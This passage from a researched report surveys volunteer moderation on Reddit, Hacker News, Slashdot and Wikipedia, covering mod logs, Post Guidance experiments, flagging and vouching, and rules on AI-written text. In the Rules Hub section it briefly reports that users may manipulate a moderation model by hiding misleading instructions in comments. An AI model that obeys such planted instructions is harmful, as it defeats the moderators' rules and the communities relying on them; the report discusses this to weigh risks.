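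Some collisions produce opposite decisions, which teams may then discuss and learn from. Otherwise, a case gets a second opinion only if someone asks for one. About 58% of the moderators said they consult colleagues while reviewing reports, and 38% said they do not. Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Needling Through the Threads*, mention a tool called Venire that identifies reports on which moderators are likely to disagree. A team could use it to choose which reports to discuss, and leave each of the others to a single moderator.

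The queue also drops an item as soon as a moderator acts on it. A moderator who removes an abusive comment but still needs to lock the discussion and ban the author has to find both again.

#### Reasons to avoid it

Only four of the 110 moderators did not use the queue. Their reasons included having too few reports to justify it, having too little information to decide, and generally disliking moderating on a separate page. One of them runs two communities with millions of members each and relies on AutoModerator and custom AI tools for most of the work, so that moderators can concentrate on building the community. This saves a lot of time but requires much more confidence in the filters, because hardly anyone checks for their mistakes.

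People can also abuse the queue by filing false reports. Moderators of Jewish communities told the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, that users sometimes report comments that are months old, and a volunteer then has to review each one. A report takes a few seconds to file and often longer to judge, so a handful of hostile users can keep a whole team busy.

The survey relies on moderators' descriptions of their own work, which may make it sound more orderly than it is. The researchers also stopped recruiting early because a controversy over a covert experiment on r/changemyview had made moderators wary of academics.

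### Measuring moderators' work

Moderators' logs give a more direct record. Reddit automatically records every action that moderators take with its built-in tools, but normally only a community's own moderators can read the log. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, obtained logs from 126 communities, covering over three million actions by more than 900 accounts. Bots took 73% of the actions. These are some of the daily totals:

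| Action | By people | By bots |
|---|---|---|
| Remove posts and comments | 2,298 | 7,222 |
| Approve posts and comments | 2,176 | 218 |
| Change the labels on posts | 796 | 271 |
| Ignore reports | 334 | 6 |
| Ban or unban users | 220 | 20 |

Bots made about three-quarters of the removals, and people made about nine-tenths of the approvals. Much of the human work was evidently reviewing flagged items and deciding to leave them up. Outsiders can hardly ever see approvals, so a study that counts only removals misses nearly half of the human decisions to remove or approve.

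Li and colleagues report that removing comments may account for as little as 2% of the human work, the low end of a wide range. Across the whole sample, it made up about a fifth of people's actions. The sample is also unusual, because two-thirds of the communities already published their logs, and many of those covered niche subjects or strongly opposed censorship. The other 42 came from 400 communities that the researchers picked at random and invited, plus a few with the same moderators.

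*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022), by the same researchers, estimates how long the work takes. A log shows when each action ended but not when it began, so the researchers used the time since the moderator's previous action if it was no more than 60 seconds. For longer gaps, they used that moderator's median time for that type of action. They then used a statistical model to extend the results from their sample to all of Reddit's active moderators, about 21,500 people.

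Reddit's volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, by one estimate. At $20 an hour, the median rate that American freelance moderators advertised, their work was worth $3.4 million a year, or about 3% of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

The true figure is higher, because the logs leave out messages to and from users, discussions among moderators, and the time a moderator spends reading a long argument before deciding to do nothing. Divided evenly, 466 hours would be about 78 seconds a day for each active moderator, but just over half of the respondents to Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey said they spend six hours a week or more. The respondents may be more committed than most moderators, but they were presumably also counting time that no log records.

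Moderators also divide the work very unevenly. In the sample, the most active 10% of moderators did 68% of the work, and the median moderator spent 10 seconds a day on it. A long list of moderators can therefore give a false impression of how many people would notice a problem, or of what would happen if two or three of them left.

### The 2023 protest

Volunteers can also stop work together. In June 2023, moderators closed many communities to protest changes that were forcing popular third-party apps to shut down. Reddit's business depended on those communities, but moderators controlled the settings that opened and closed them. Peters reported in *Reddit pressures mods to end the blackout* that a staff member had told moderators the company expected the communities to reopen. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, suggested that the company might let users vote moderators out, though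 a staff member later said it had no such plan.

The protest showed that a site cannot assume its unpaid moderators will keep working, but the company still had final authority over who could moderate. It could replace uncooperative volunteers, at the risk of losing people who knew their communities' unwritten norms.

Reddit later used this power to limit how many large communities one person can run. From December 2025, anyone already moderating five or more communities with at least 100,000 visitors every 28 days could not join the moderation team of another community that size. The company said it would remove those still over the limit after March 2026, according to *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*. The limit makes it harder for a few people to control much of the site, but it also removes some of the most experienced moderators from communities they know.

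### Written rules as instructions to a model

In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses a large language model to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. Reddit plans to eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions with Rules Hub and other new tools, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that Rules Hub is optional and that Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities before the announcement. Moderators can choose which rules it enforces and whether it sends a suspected violation to the queue, hides it or removes it. They can also preview its effects and read logs of its actions, according to a Reddit statement in Social Media Today.

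The personal finance community shows why moderators might want this. A capable model could tell that the newcomer's question about a referral link is not an advertisement, and it would probably recognise "r3ferral" as well. The moderators could write "no advertising" in plain English without needing a colleague who can program AutoModerator.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, acknowledge that using a language model could save moderators time and emotional strain, and would let them change a policy by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model. But they doubt that written instructions control a model reliably enough. The model's developer has already given it instructions that take priority over the moderators', and users may be able to manipulate the model by putting hidden or misleading instructions in a comment.

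Their main objection, which would remain even if the model followed instructions perfectly, is that moderators do more than apply the words of a rule. They also discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and revise the rule when it leads to a bad result. Suppose a member of the finance community shares a free budgeting spreadsheet she made, and the rules forbid self-promotion. One moderator might want to remove the post and another to keep it. After talking to her, they might decide that the rule was meant for people selling things, and rewrite it. If a model removes the post, the moderators may never learn that their rule had this effect.

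Neumann and colleagues worry that volunteers who no longer apply the rules themselves will gradually lose touch with the community and become worse at writing them. Moderators might also reword rules to suit the model, or keep their instructions secret so that people can't get around them. Members would then find it harder to know the rules or challenge a decision. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for what it does.

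The paper includes no experiment measuring these losses, and its comparison with careful human deliberation somewhat overstates how carefully moderators deliberate. AutoModerator already removes posts without discussion. One moderator in the 2025 survey said it was trivial to clear a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. A language model might handle many of those items at least as well, with little loss of deliberation.

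The objection is much stronger when a model removes posts automatically and moderators stop reading them. It also applies to unwritten norms. The design firm ZURB relays one moderator's complaint that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that most norms were not in the rules. Moderators could write more of them down, which would help newcomers as well as the model. For cases like the spreadsheet, they would still need to hear appeals and read some of what the model removes, which would take up part of the time it saves.

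## Reddit experiments in preventing rule-breaking

AutoModerator and the moderation queue mostly deal with things people have already posted. Moderators would have less to review if fewer people broke the rules, and researchers have studied three ways to prevent rule-breaking on Reddit. Moderators can display the rules before people write, give a reason when they remove something, or have a program point out a mistake while the author can still fix it.

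The evidence is stronger for posted rules and draft checks than for removals and explanations. Researchers tested the first two in randomised experiments, where chance decided which discussions or users got the treatment. The studies of removals and explanations are observational. Moderators chose what to remove and when to explain, so the researchers had to find fair comparisons afterwards.

### Posting the rules

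In 2016, the r/science community, which discusses new research, had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who were removing roughly 52% of newcomers' comments. Displaying the rules might reduce rule-breaking, but it might also discourage people from commenting or give troublemakers ideas.

*Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (2019) reports an experiment that Nathan Matias ran with Reddit moderators. For 29 days, a bot placed a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The notice listed the rules, explained the penalties for breaking them and gave the number of moderators. The moderators changed their own view of the site so that they could not tell which discussions had the notice, since knowing might have affected what they removed. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions, which received 18,264 comments from newcomers.

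When a notice displayed the rules, newcomers' comments were about 8 percentage points more likely to comply with them, and newcomers wrote 70% more comments on average.

Matias warns in his own account of the experiment, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, that the total number of removals may have risen, so the moderators did not necessarily have less to do. Suppose a discussion without the notice gets 100 comments from newcomers, and moderators remove 52. With the notice it gets 170, and if moderators remove 44% of them, that makes about 75 removals. The number of acceptable comments roughly doubles, from 48 to 95, which is good for the community, but the removal rate would have had to fall to about 31% to keep the moderators' work constant.

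An early analysis by Matias (2016) supports the same conclusion. It estimated that the notice increased total removals by 36% in ordinary discussions. That figure includes removals by AutoModerator, so the effect on human moderators' workload is unclear.

The same analysis covered 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where the result was the opposite. Removals fell by 29%, but comments fell by 54%, so the notice must have put off a larger share of the acceptable comments than of the bad ones. The notice in these sessions was longer and told academics how to get a label showing their expertise, which may have led other people to think they were not welcome. This is only a hint, because there were just 24 sessions and Matias had not planned the comparison in advance. It does show the danger of judging a notice by removals alone, because a notice that drives people away will also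 reduce removals.

The bot could observe only people who commented, so it is unclear whether the notice made the same people behave better or attracted better-behaved people, though either would be good enough for a moderator trying to clear a queue.

Reminders do not always work. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people using a simulated social media feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, and others encouraged calm or empathy. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Participants saw a general message when they entered the site, while r/science put specific rules and penalties directly above the discussion. That may explain why the results differed, but neither experiment tested it.

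### Removing a comment and explaining why

By the time moderators remove a comment, they have already spent time on it. Removing it saves them time only if its author or an onlooker breaks fewer rules later.

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Each removal counts as a formal warning, and a third within six months brings a temporary ban. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studies what commenters did after a removal, using the moderators' records of 22,788 removed comments.

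In 2,752 cases where the author had written at least ten comments on either side of a removal, rule-breaking rose before the removal and fell after it. The removal may not have caused the fall, because people often calm down after losing their temper even if nobody intervenes.

To separate the two, the researchers took advantage of the moderators' delays. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some authors kept commenting in the meantime. Suppose that Ana and Ben each post an insult at noon. A moderator removes Ana's at three o'clock and Ben's at four. The researchers compare the last comment each of them wrote before three with the first they wrote after three, while Ben's insult was still up. Both have had three hours to cool down, but only Ana has had a comment removed. The estimated effect of the removal is:

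(Ana after − Ana before) − (Ben after − Ben before)

This works only if the length of the delay is unrelated to how people were going to behave, but moderators might deal with the worst offenders first. The researchers therefore paired people whose delays were as similar as possible, and checked that both groups had been breaking the rules at similar rates before the first removal.

The researchers made this comparison for 1,139 pairs of commenters within the discussion where the removal happened, and for 775 pairs in other discussions. In both, having a comment removed made a person's next comment less likely to break the rules. The researchers found no good evidence that removal also reduced swearing, made people more persuasive or led them to write more.

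The result covers one comment before the removal and one after it, so it does not show lasting reform. It also leaves out everyone who quit, and people were somewhat more likely to leave r/changemyview after a removal than after other comments. Some may have returned under new names. The community is unusually well moderated, and its moderators typically reply to explain why they removed a comment and how to appeal. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the removal from that of the explanation.

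Evidence from Facebook, where programs score comments and delete those above a threshold, offers some support. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) compared the later conduct of people whose comments scored just above or just below the threshold, much as TeBlunthuis and colleagues did with Wikipedia's flags. They concluded that automated moderation increased compliance with Facebook's guidelines.

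#### The value of a reason

Many Reddit users whose posts are removed do not know what they did wrong. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators or programs had removed their posts. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

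*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined behaviour, rather than opinions, in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations for removals had lower odds of having later posts removed. This is a correlation, even after statistical adjustment for other differences. Moderators may explain removals more readily to people who seem willing to learn, and communities that give reasons may also have clearer rules.

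The researchers found that explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots in preventing later removals. This suggests that moderators can get most of the benefit from a prewritten message that names the broken rule, without spending time on individual explanations that could cancel out the saving. But an average over so many communities may hide large differences. *Who, Why, and How*, a more recent observational study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit, criticises earlier research for treating moderation as uniform. It examines how users' reactions depend on who acts, what the violation was and how the message is worded.

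A public explanation can also reach people who have done nothing wrong. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, found that users of r/AskReddit and r/science who had seen explanations given to others went on to post more than similar users who had not. That helps a community that wants more participation, but more posts can mean more reviewing, as on r/science.

Visible moderation can also cause problems. In *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, a study of r/AskHistorians, Gilbert (2020) found that people often saw visible removals as censorship. In one popular discussion, moderators who were answering the question and keeping order received abusive messages.

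Asking users to correct their own posts takes even more work than explaining a removal. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online discussion among people who run forums about the 2019 study, one participant said that moderators have no time to write to a user, note the request, check whether the user made the change and write again if not. While the moderator waited for the change, the target of a personal attack could still read it.

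### Catching mistakes in drafts

While a user types a post, Reddit's Post Guidance automatically checks the draft against rules written by the community's moderators. For example, r/AskReddit requires every title to end with a question mark. If the user leaves out the question mark, Post Guidance can display a message and block the post until the user adds it. Moderators can also have it check for particular words or patterns, and can choose to warn the user without blocking the post.

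Post Guidance is a form of review before publication, but it has no queue, and the author of the post does the extra work. Facebook groups can instead require moderators to approve every post by hand. This reduced low-quality posts, but some very active groups had to organise moderators in shifts around the clock.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Post Guidance on 97,616 users in 33 Reddit communities in the summer of 2023. Everyone who began a post there on the newer desktop site had a 50% chance of getting Post Guidance. The researchers then followed each person for 28 days.

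| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Times users began a post | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% |

Users with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number that survived rose by 5.8% (95% interval 0.6% to 11.2%). The number of removed posts fell by 27%, from about 30,200 to 22,000. Some people must have corrected their drafts, and others gave up. A few of those who gave up may have had something worthwhile to say, but the communities did not end up with fewer acceptable posts.

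#### Effects on moderators' work

AutoModerator removed 35% fewer posts and comments by users who had Post Guidance, and other members reported their posts 9% less often. Moderators spend time on both removed and reported items, so the researchers conclude that moderators' workload fell. That is probably right, but the study did not measure how long moderators worked. Many of AutoModerator's removals take up nobody's time unless the author complains or a moderator checks them, and writing the rules for Post Guidance also takes work.

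The number of posts and comments that moderators removed by hand did not clearly change. The estimate was a 2.7% increase, with an interval from a 1.7% decrease to a 7.2% increase. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out, with some people abandoning posts that a moderator would have had to remove and others learning how to get a bad post past the filters. If the finance community's moderators used Post Guidance to forbid the word "referral", a spammer would immediately learn which word to misspell. AutoModerator's rules are often similar, so the altered post might get past it too, leaving a moderator to deal with it.

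To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the users who had submitted a post. Among them, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from people with Post Guidance. This fits the suspicion, but the comparison is no longer properly randomised because Post Guidance had affected who submitted a post. The researchers recommend keeping AutoModerator for spammers and using Post Guidance for people who want to follow the rules.

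The effects of Post Guidance were about the same for people who had visited the community in the previous 90 days and people who had not, even though newcomers know the rules least. Perhaps many regular visitors do not know the rules very well either, or forget them. The number of surviving posts rose most in communities that wrote more than seven rules for Post Guidance or had previously relied heavily on AutoModerator, perhaps because they had more rules that a program could check.

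Posts by people with Post Guidance also received 36% more upvotes and 29% more comments. That suggests the posts were better, but the gain might shrink if everyone had Post Guidance, because the two groups' posts competed for the same readers' attention.

All 33 communities had volunteered or accepted an invitation, and Reddit employees helped some of them improve their rules. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Reddit. The experiment left out the mobile app, whose users may behave differently. The version of Post Guidance it tested could check only for patterns in the text, so it could not help with a rule such as "be kind". The researchers suggest that a language model could handle such rules, though moderators might lose some control.

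### What prevention asks of contributors

Posted rules, explanations and draft checks all depend, to varying degrees, on contributors reading the message, remembering it and caring about their standing in the community.

People can scroll past a notice at the top of a discussion or ignore a message about a removed post. They are less likely to overlook Post Guidance when it blocks their draft. Explanations for removals depend most on memory, because people may not have a chance to apply them until weeks later. A posted notice is there when the person writes, and Post Guidance repeats its message whenever a draft breaks the same rule. There is little evidence on how long any lesson lasts without a reminder, since Srinivasan and colleagues looked only at the next comment and the people in the Post Guidance experiment had the program running throughout.

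People with standing in a community have a reason to comply even with rules they disagree with. A regular member of r/changemyview who has had two comments removed could be temporarily banned after a third. A ban matters much less to someone who can open a new account in a minute.

Some people follow rules without any such incentive. *Why people follow rules* (2025) reports experiments in which 14,034 participants moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line and lost money for every second they took. The instructions told participants to wait at a red light, but also made clear that they could earn more by ignoring this rule. People still tended to wait. Moderators can probably count on similar goodwill from many newcomers who do not know the rules. But a spammer may read the message carefully and use it to write a post that the filter will miss.

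## Flags, vouches and paid moderators on Hacker News

Reddit's draft checks work best when authors are willing to fix their own mistakes. Hacker News depends more on its readers, who vote on posts, flag those they think don't belong and can restore posts that others have wrongly hidden. Only two people moderate the forum publicly, and both work for its owner, Y Combinator.

Daniel Gackle, known to users as dang, has been in charge since 2014. Graham announced the appointment in *Meet the People Taking over Hacker News* (2014) and noted that Gackle had already done most of the moderating for 18 months. In April 2025, Gackle introduced Tom Howard as the second public moderator in *Tell HN*. Howard had been moderating for years without posting as a moderator, so there may be others users do not know about.

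There is less systematic research on Hacker News than on Wikipedia or Reddit. Most of the evidence comes from the site's documentation, dang's comments and users who have tried to work out what happens out of public view. The moderators know the system best, but their accounts may be biased because they are describing their own work.

### From a flag to a dead post

A story's position on the front page depends first on upvotes. According to the FAQ of Hacker News, the basic formula divides a story's points by a power of its age:

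ranking score = points ÷ ageᵏ

The FAQ gives no value for k. If k is 2 and age is in hours, a five-hour-old story with 100 points scores 100 ÷ 25 = 4, while a two-hour-old story with 30 points scores 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 and ranks higher.

Users cannot vote a story down, but they can flag it once they have about 30 karma, which is roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes. In *An Update on Hacker News*, Altman (2014) described this threshold as low enough for nearly everyone to help. It still stops people from flagging with a brand-new account.

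Flags lower a story's rank, as dang explained in about 2016. If enough accumulate, the software kills the story. A dead story accepts no new comments, and only users who have turned on the "showdead" setting can see it. In the invented example, flags that halved the newer story's score to 3.75 would put it just below the older one, long before the software killed it. The FAQ does not give the real weight of a flag or the number needed to kill a post.

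To flag a comment, a user must first open the comment's own page. This extra click is meant to discourage impulsive flagging. A user who just doesn't want to see a story can hide it without affecting anyone else.

Users with enough karma can also downvote comments, which makes them fade. In 2014 the site briefly killed comments that had collected enough downvotes, but it reversed the change after users objected that this was too harsh a punishment for an unpopular opinion. It kept another change, which lowered the number of flags needed to kill a comment, and Altman reported few unfair results. Users can therefore downvote a comment because they disagree with it, but they are supposed to flag a post only if it breaks the rules or does not belong, a distinction some of them ignore.

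Software can push a story down without any flags. The FAQ lists anti-abuse programs, adjustments for particular accounts and websites, and a program that demotes "overheated" discussions. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) tried to infer the last of these penalties by recording the top stories every minute. One article fell from 5th place to 22nd as soon as it had 40 comments, and a user's project for obtaining health records dropped from 17th to outside the top 60 at the same point. The trigger may have changed since then, but when a popular story suddenly vanishes, readers still usually cannot tell whether a program, other users or a moderator was responsible.

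### Rescuing dead posts

*Two HN Announcements* (Altman, 2015) introduced vouching in a part written by dang. A vouch is the opposite of a flag. If enough users vouch for a dead post, the software restores it, though again the FAQ gives no number. Vouching requires the same 30 karma as flagging.

The moderators wanted vouching to correct unfair flags and mistakes by software filters, and to save good comments from banned accounts, whose posts normally go dead. For those accounts, vouching works like review before publication, since their comments start out hidden and readers can release the good ones. Tran and colleagues proposed something similar for Wikipedia edits from the Tor network.

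To rescue a dead comment, however, a user must have "showdead" turned on, notice that the comment deserves better and open its own page to find the vouch link. Most readers probably never change the setting, so most of the people who could rescue a dead post never see it.

Moderators on Hacker News still have the final say, although dang wrote in the 2015 announcement that the idea was to let the community make the final call on decisions by moderators and software. The moderators review vouched posts and can take away the right to vouch. They can also turn off flags they consider unfair and take away the right to flag.

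In July 2026 levkk started a discussion in *Ask HN* about labelling AI-generated articles, where the user sph complained about having lost the right to vouch years earlier. When dang challenged sph to produce the evidence, sph quoted the moderators' emails. The moderators had written that sph vouched for too many comments that were insubstantial, inflammatory or against the guidelines, and had offered to reconsider after a run of better choices. To sph, this meant having to read dang's mind. In reply, dang wrote that users who judge by the guidelines rather than by their own likes and dislikes will usually agree with the moderators, and that he and Howard disagree about individual cases too.

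Withdrawing these rights makes the remaining flags and vouches more accurate by the moderators' standards. But it also excludes people who disagree with those standards, and they may be the most likely to vouch for a post that the moderators were wrong to kill.

Some users are not sure which rights they have. One participant in the same discussion suspected that the moderators had silently disabled his flags. Another thought he had lost the ability to vouch for comments, until dang told him that his account was fine and that vouch links appear only on dead posts.

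### Who flags political stories

When a political story disappears from the front page, users often suspect a campaign. In early 2026 dang examined every account that had flagged one disputed story. There were so many that this took him a long time, and about half a dozen seemed to flag for purely political reasons. To show that the others had wider interests, he listed more than 50 other stories they had flagged, including an introduction to database indexes, a guide to werewolf romances and a report of a massacre in Iran.

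He believes that flags on political stories usually come both from users who want little or no politics on the site and from users who dislike the politics of the particular story. Nearly all the accounts are well established, so he is not very worried that they are fake or paid. If an account flags only political stories and always favours the same side, the moderators usually take away its right to flag.

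This is good evidence that single-purpose accounts did not bury the story on their own, but weaker evidence about everyone else's motives. Somebody who flags spam every day, and also flags every article critical of a favourite politician, would pass the test. Half a dozen abusive accounts could also determine whether a story with fewer flags gets buried, depending on how many flags that takes. Outsiders cannot check, because they cannot see who flagged what. One user replied to dang that they ultimately had to trust him.

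A flag also comes without an explanation, so moderators have to guess the reason. In the July 2026 discussion, dang said he expected to add a step asking users for a reason, with choices such as spam, off-topic, mean or AI-generated. Reasons would let moderators sort flags by type. They might also expose misuse, such as a user who flags only one party's news as off-topic. But users who flag a post because they dislike it can still choose a respectable reason, and the extra step may discourage some honest flags.

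The site bans AI-generated comments but had no such rule for articles, so a user immediately asked whether the plan made being AI-generated grounds for flagging an article. In reply, dang said he was not yet sure but conceded that this would follow from his plan. Users will inevitably infer from a menu of reasons which complaints the moderators consider valid.

### Careless comments and public rulings

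Flags are better at catching deliberate abuse than thoughtlessness. Willison (2024) quotes dang as saying that spam could kill the site if it grew enormously, but that low-quality comments are by far the harder problem. He meant dull or unkind remarks by otherwise good users who do not realise what they are doing. He thought the community already flagged and reported bad actors fairly well.

Careless comments are awkward to moderate because the usual penalties are too harsh. Killing a mildly sarcastic remark seems petty, and banning its author could remove someone who usually writes well. The moderators often reply in public instead, asking the person to stop and explaining why. Other readers see these replies, which over the years have become a large body of rulings.

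embedding-shape, in *Ask HN*, began a discussion in December 2025 in which a user called tptacek compared the arrangement to common law, where judges' past decisions guide later ones. In his analogy the written guidelines are like a constitution and the moderators' comments are the precedents. They have ruled against diagnosing people's mental health over the internet, for example, and against using the announcement of somebody else's project to promote one's own. The guidelines page mentions neither.

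The Hacker News guidelines run to fewer than 1,000 words. If they were longer, tptacek argued, nobody would read them all, and people would dispute the exact wording of every addition. He had once pressed dang to add more rules but came to prefer the existing approach. In about 2020 dang also defended simple rules, saying that attempts to cover every case only create more borderline cases and more literal-minded objections. In March 2026 he called Hacker News a "spirit-of-the-law place" and said its moderators consciously avoid making the rules precise. He also doubted that a general warning about fuzzy rules would help, because people take in an explanation better when a specific case comes up.

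The obvious drawback is that people may learn of a rule only by breaking it, as embedding-shape pointed out. Vague rules also make flags less useful on a site where users do most of the work of spotting problems. One participant in the December discussion said that people often hijack others' announcements, and suggested writing the rule down so that users would flag them. In July another said he had not flagged articles he considered complete nonsense, because the guidelines did not forbid nonsense. When dang asked him what he thought flagging was for, he replied that users like him could only go by the guidelines.

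The precedents are also hard to find. Users can search the moderators' comments for phrases such as "please don't", but there is no organised index. In about 2023 the user dredmorbius considered the moderation reasonably fair but said it took serious digging to find out what the policies were. The moderators sometimes turn a ruling into a written guideline, and by March 2026 they had done so with the ban on generated comments. They could choose others by regularly checking which rulings they keep having to repeat.

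### Slashdot's check on moderators

Slashdot, an older technology forum, gave users much more responsibility for judging one another's moderation. Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, studied its logs from two months in 2003. Users in good standing occasionally received five moderation points, which expired after three days. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by one, on a scale from −1 to +5, and the moderator had to choose a label such as "Insightful" or "Troll". Readers could hide comments below a score of their choice.

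Other users, called meta-moderators, then rated a selection of these decisions as fair or unfair, with the original comment and label shown for each. Slashdot used the ratings to decide who would moderate again. On Hacker News, by contrast, the moderators decide whose flags are acceptable.

In those two months, 24,069 people made 293,608 moderation decisions on 489,948 comments, and 18,799 people made nearly 1.6 million judgments of those decisions, or more than five per decision. Paid editors, who had unlimited points, made only 2.4% of the moderation decisions. If each person does a little, a community can evidently do far more checking than two employees could.

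Meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the decisions they judged. Only 453 moderators, about 2% of the total, had most of their judged decisions disputed. Agreement was much lower for decisions that reduced a comment's score (77%) than for those that raised it (94%). Flags on Hacker News are also negative judgments, so users may agree about them less than 92% of the time. The figures may also overstate agreement, since meta-moderators could see the label and may have been inclined to defer to it.

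A verdict of "unfair" counted against the moderator but did not correct the comment's score. Another moderator had to do that by moving the score the other way. Lampe and Resnick looked at decisions that at least two-thirds of meta-moderators had called unfair. Other moderators reversed 34% of those that had raised a score and 40% of those that had lowered one. The paper's abstract puts the share at about half, which is higher than these detailed results.

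Unfairly marked-down comments were least likely to be corrected when their scores were lowest, which is when they most needed it. Someone reversed the decision 57% of the time when it left a comment at +4, but only 25% of the time when it left one at −1. Low scores hid comments from many moderators as well as from ordinary readers. Dead posts on Hacker News have the same disadvantage, because most people who could vouch for them don't see them.

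Slashdot's moderation was also slow. Half of all comments on a typical story appeared within three hours, but more than 40% of the comments that eventually reached a score of +4 took longer than three hours to get there. Slashdot could have sped up the process by giving the first moderators more influence, but their mistakes would then have done more damage.

Lampe and Resnick suggested a view in which moderators would also see hidden comments that needed more attention. Once enough moderators had seen a comment and left its score alone, the software would treat the score as correct. Hacker News could adapt this by showing a few dead comments to experienced users who have not turned on "showdead". Those users would have to read some unpleasant comments, but rescuing a good one would no longer depend on the small group who already look for dead comments.

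### Buried subjects and hidden decisions

Critics have long complained that Hacker News buries certain subjects. In *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, edwintorok (2014) shared an analysis concluding that the ranking algorithm tends to penalise stories about social issues. Someone replying on the site's behalf denied this and attributed most of the effect to user flags and to software that detects coordinated voting. They acknowledged a few temporary penalties to keep follow-up stories from filling the front page, such as an earlier one on stories about the US National Security Agency. The reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that the algorithm was biased, but it is less comforting to someone who wants to discuss social issues, since the stories still fell in the rankings.

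Users have similar worries about comments. In July 2026, a reader of 15 years said flags were increasingly killing thoughtful comments just for going against the prevailing view in a discussion, on subjects such as AI, transport and housing. In April 2025, others who regularly read dead comments had said they rarely saw one that had been killed unfairly. These impressions are hard to reconcile without data, and readers who share the majority's opinions may be slower to notice when a dissenting comment has been unfairly killed. In April 2025, dang answered that users should vouch for good comments instead of complaining about censorship.

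Many critics would like a public log of moderators' actions. Around 2020, dang said he feared that a log would multiply accusations, because almost any decision can be misinterpreted and explaining each one takes a lot of energy. He says moderators try to do only what they could defend to the community and what most of it would support. Around 2024, he added that users who trust the moderators don't need a log, and that publishing one wouldn't persuade the rest to trust them. He prefers to answer questions individually, and anyone can email the moderators.

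A log is also useful to people who have not made up their minds, though he may be right about the most suspicious readers. McGrady's study of Wikipedia's block log found that administrators were giving vaguer reasons for blocks, a trend that no one could have seen from a single block. Readers cannot tell from answers to individual questions whether moderators have become stricter, or whether users flag one side's stories more readily than the other's. Hacker News could publish monthly totals of flags, vouches and reversals without opening particular decisions to argument.

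Outsiders have tried to collect the evidence themselves. For *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, DeVault (2017) gathered data from the site every five minutes, and he later revised the article after the moderators sent him clarifications. In August 2024, dang explained that the site had removed dead and flagged posts from its public data feed because other websites were displaying them as if they were ordinary posts (Willison, 2024). The change addressed a real problem, but it made such research harder by removing the most convenient record of posts the system hides.

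The gap matters most for stories about Y Combinator. According to the FAQ, the moderators are editorially independent and intervene less when a story is about the company or a startup it has funded. They have a good reason to keep that promise, since losing users' goodwill would hurt the company more than an unfavorable story. But a user who suspects they have broken it can appeal only to the moderators or to the company that employs them. On Croatian Wikipedia, complaints that went back to the people in charge achieved little for years.

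## AI-written text and AI agents on sites run by volunteers

In March 2026, Hacker News added a ban on AI-generated comments to its guidelines, and the English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using large language models to write article text. On Reddit, each community sets its own rule. All these rules depend on volunteers recognising AI output, but volunteers built most of their tools and habits to deal with insults, spam and clumsy edits. Those tools often miss text from a language model because it is usually polite, grammatical and on topic, even when it is false.

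### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Wikipedia's editors soon began finding its text in articles. In 2023 they considered a ban too harsh, because some experienced editors found language models useful for starting drafts. A group of volunteers instead founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, which looks for bad AI text and repairs or removes it. They have deleted some complete hoaxes, which a person once had to make up sentence by sentence.

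In 2024, researchers at Princeton University estimated the scale of the problem by running detection software on about 3,000 English articles created that August. They had set the software to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, and it flagged about 5% of the new ones. If it still wrongly flagged 1% of human work, roughly one in five of the flagged articles had a human author. That is accurate enough for an estimate, but a volunteer could not fairly delete an article just because the software flagged it.

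#### Deletion without a discussion

Editors normally discuss a doubtful article for a week before an administrator deletes it, and readers can see it in the meantime. In August 2025 the English edition extended speedy deletion, which needs no discussion, to articles that appear to come straight from a language model. The rule requires a sign that nobody checked the text before posting it:

- words that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
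- references to works that do not exist
- citations that make no sense, such as a paper about beetles in an article on computing

An administrator can confirm any of these signs in a minute or two without knowing the subject. A program can even catch some invented references without looking them up, because the last digit of a book's ISBN depends on the others and about nine in ten made-up numbers fail that check. The rule also avoids an argument over how much help from AI is too much, because it covers only drafts that the author evidently didn't read, such as those that still contain the chatbot's greeting. It therefore misses anyone who reads the draft and removes these signs.

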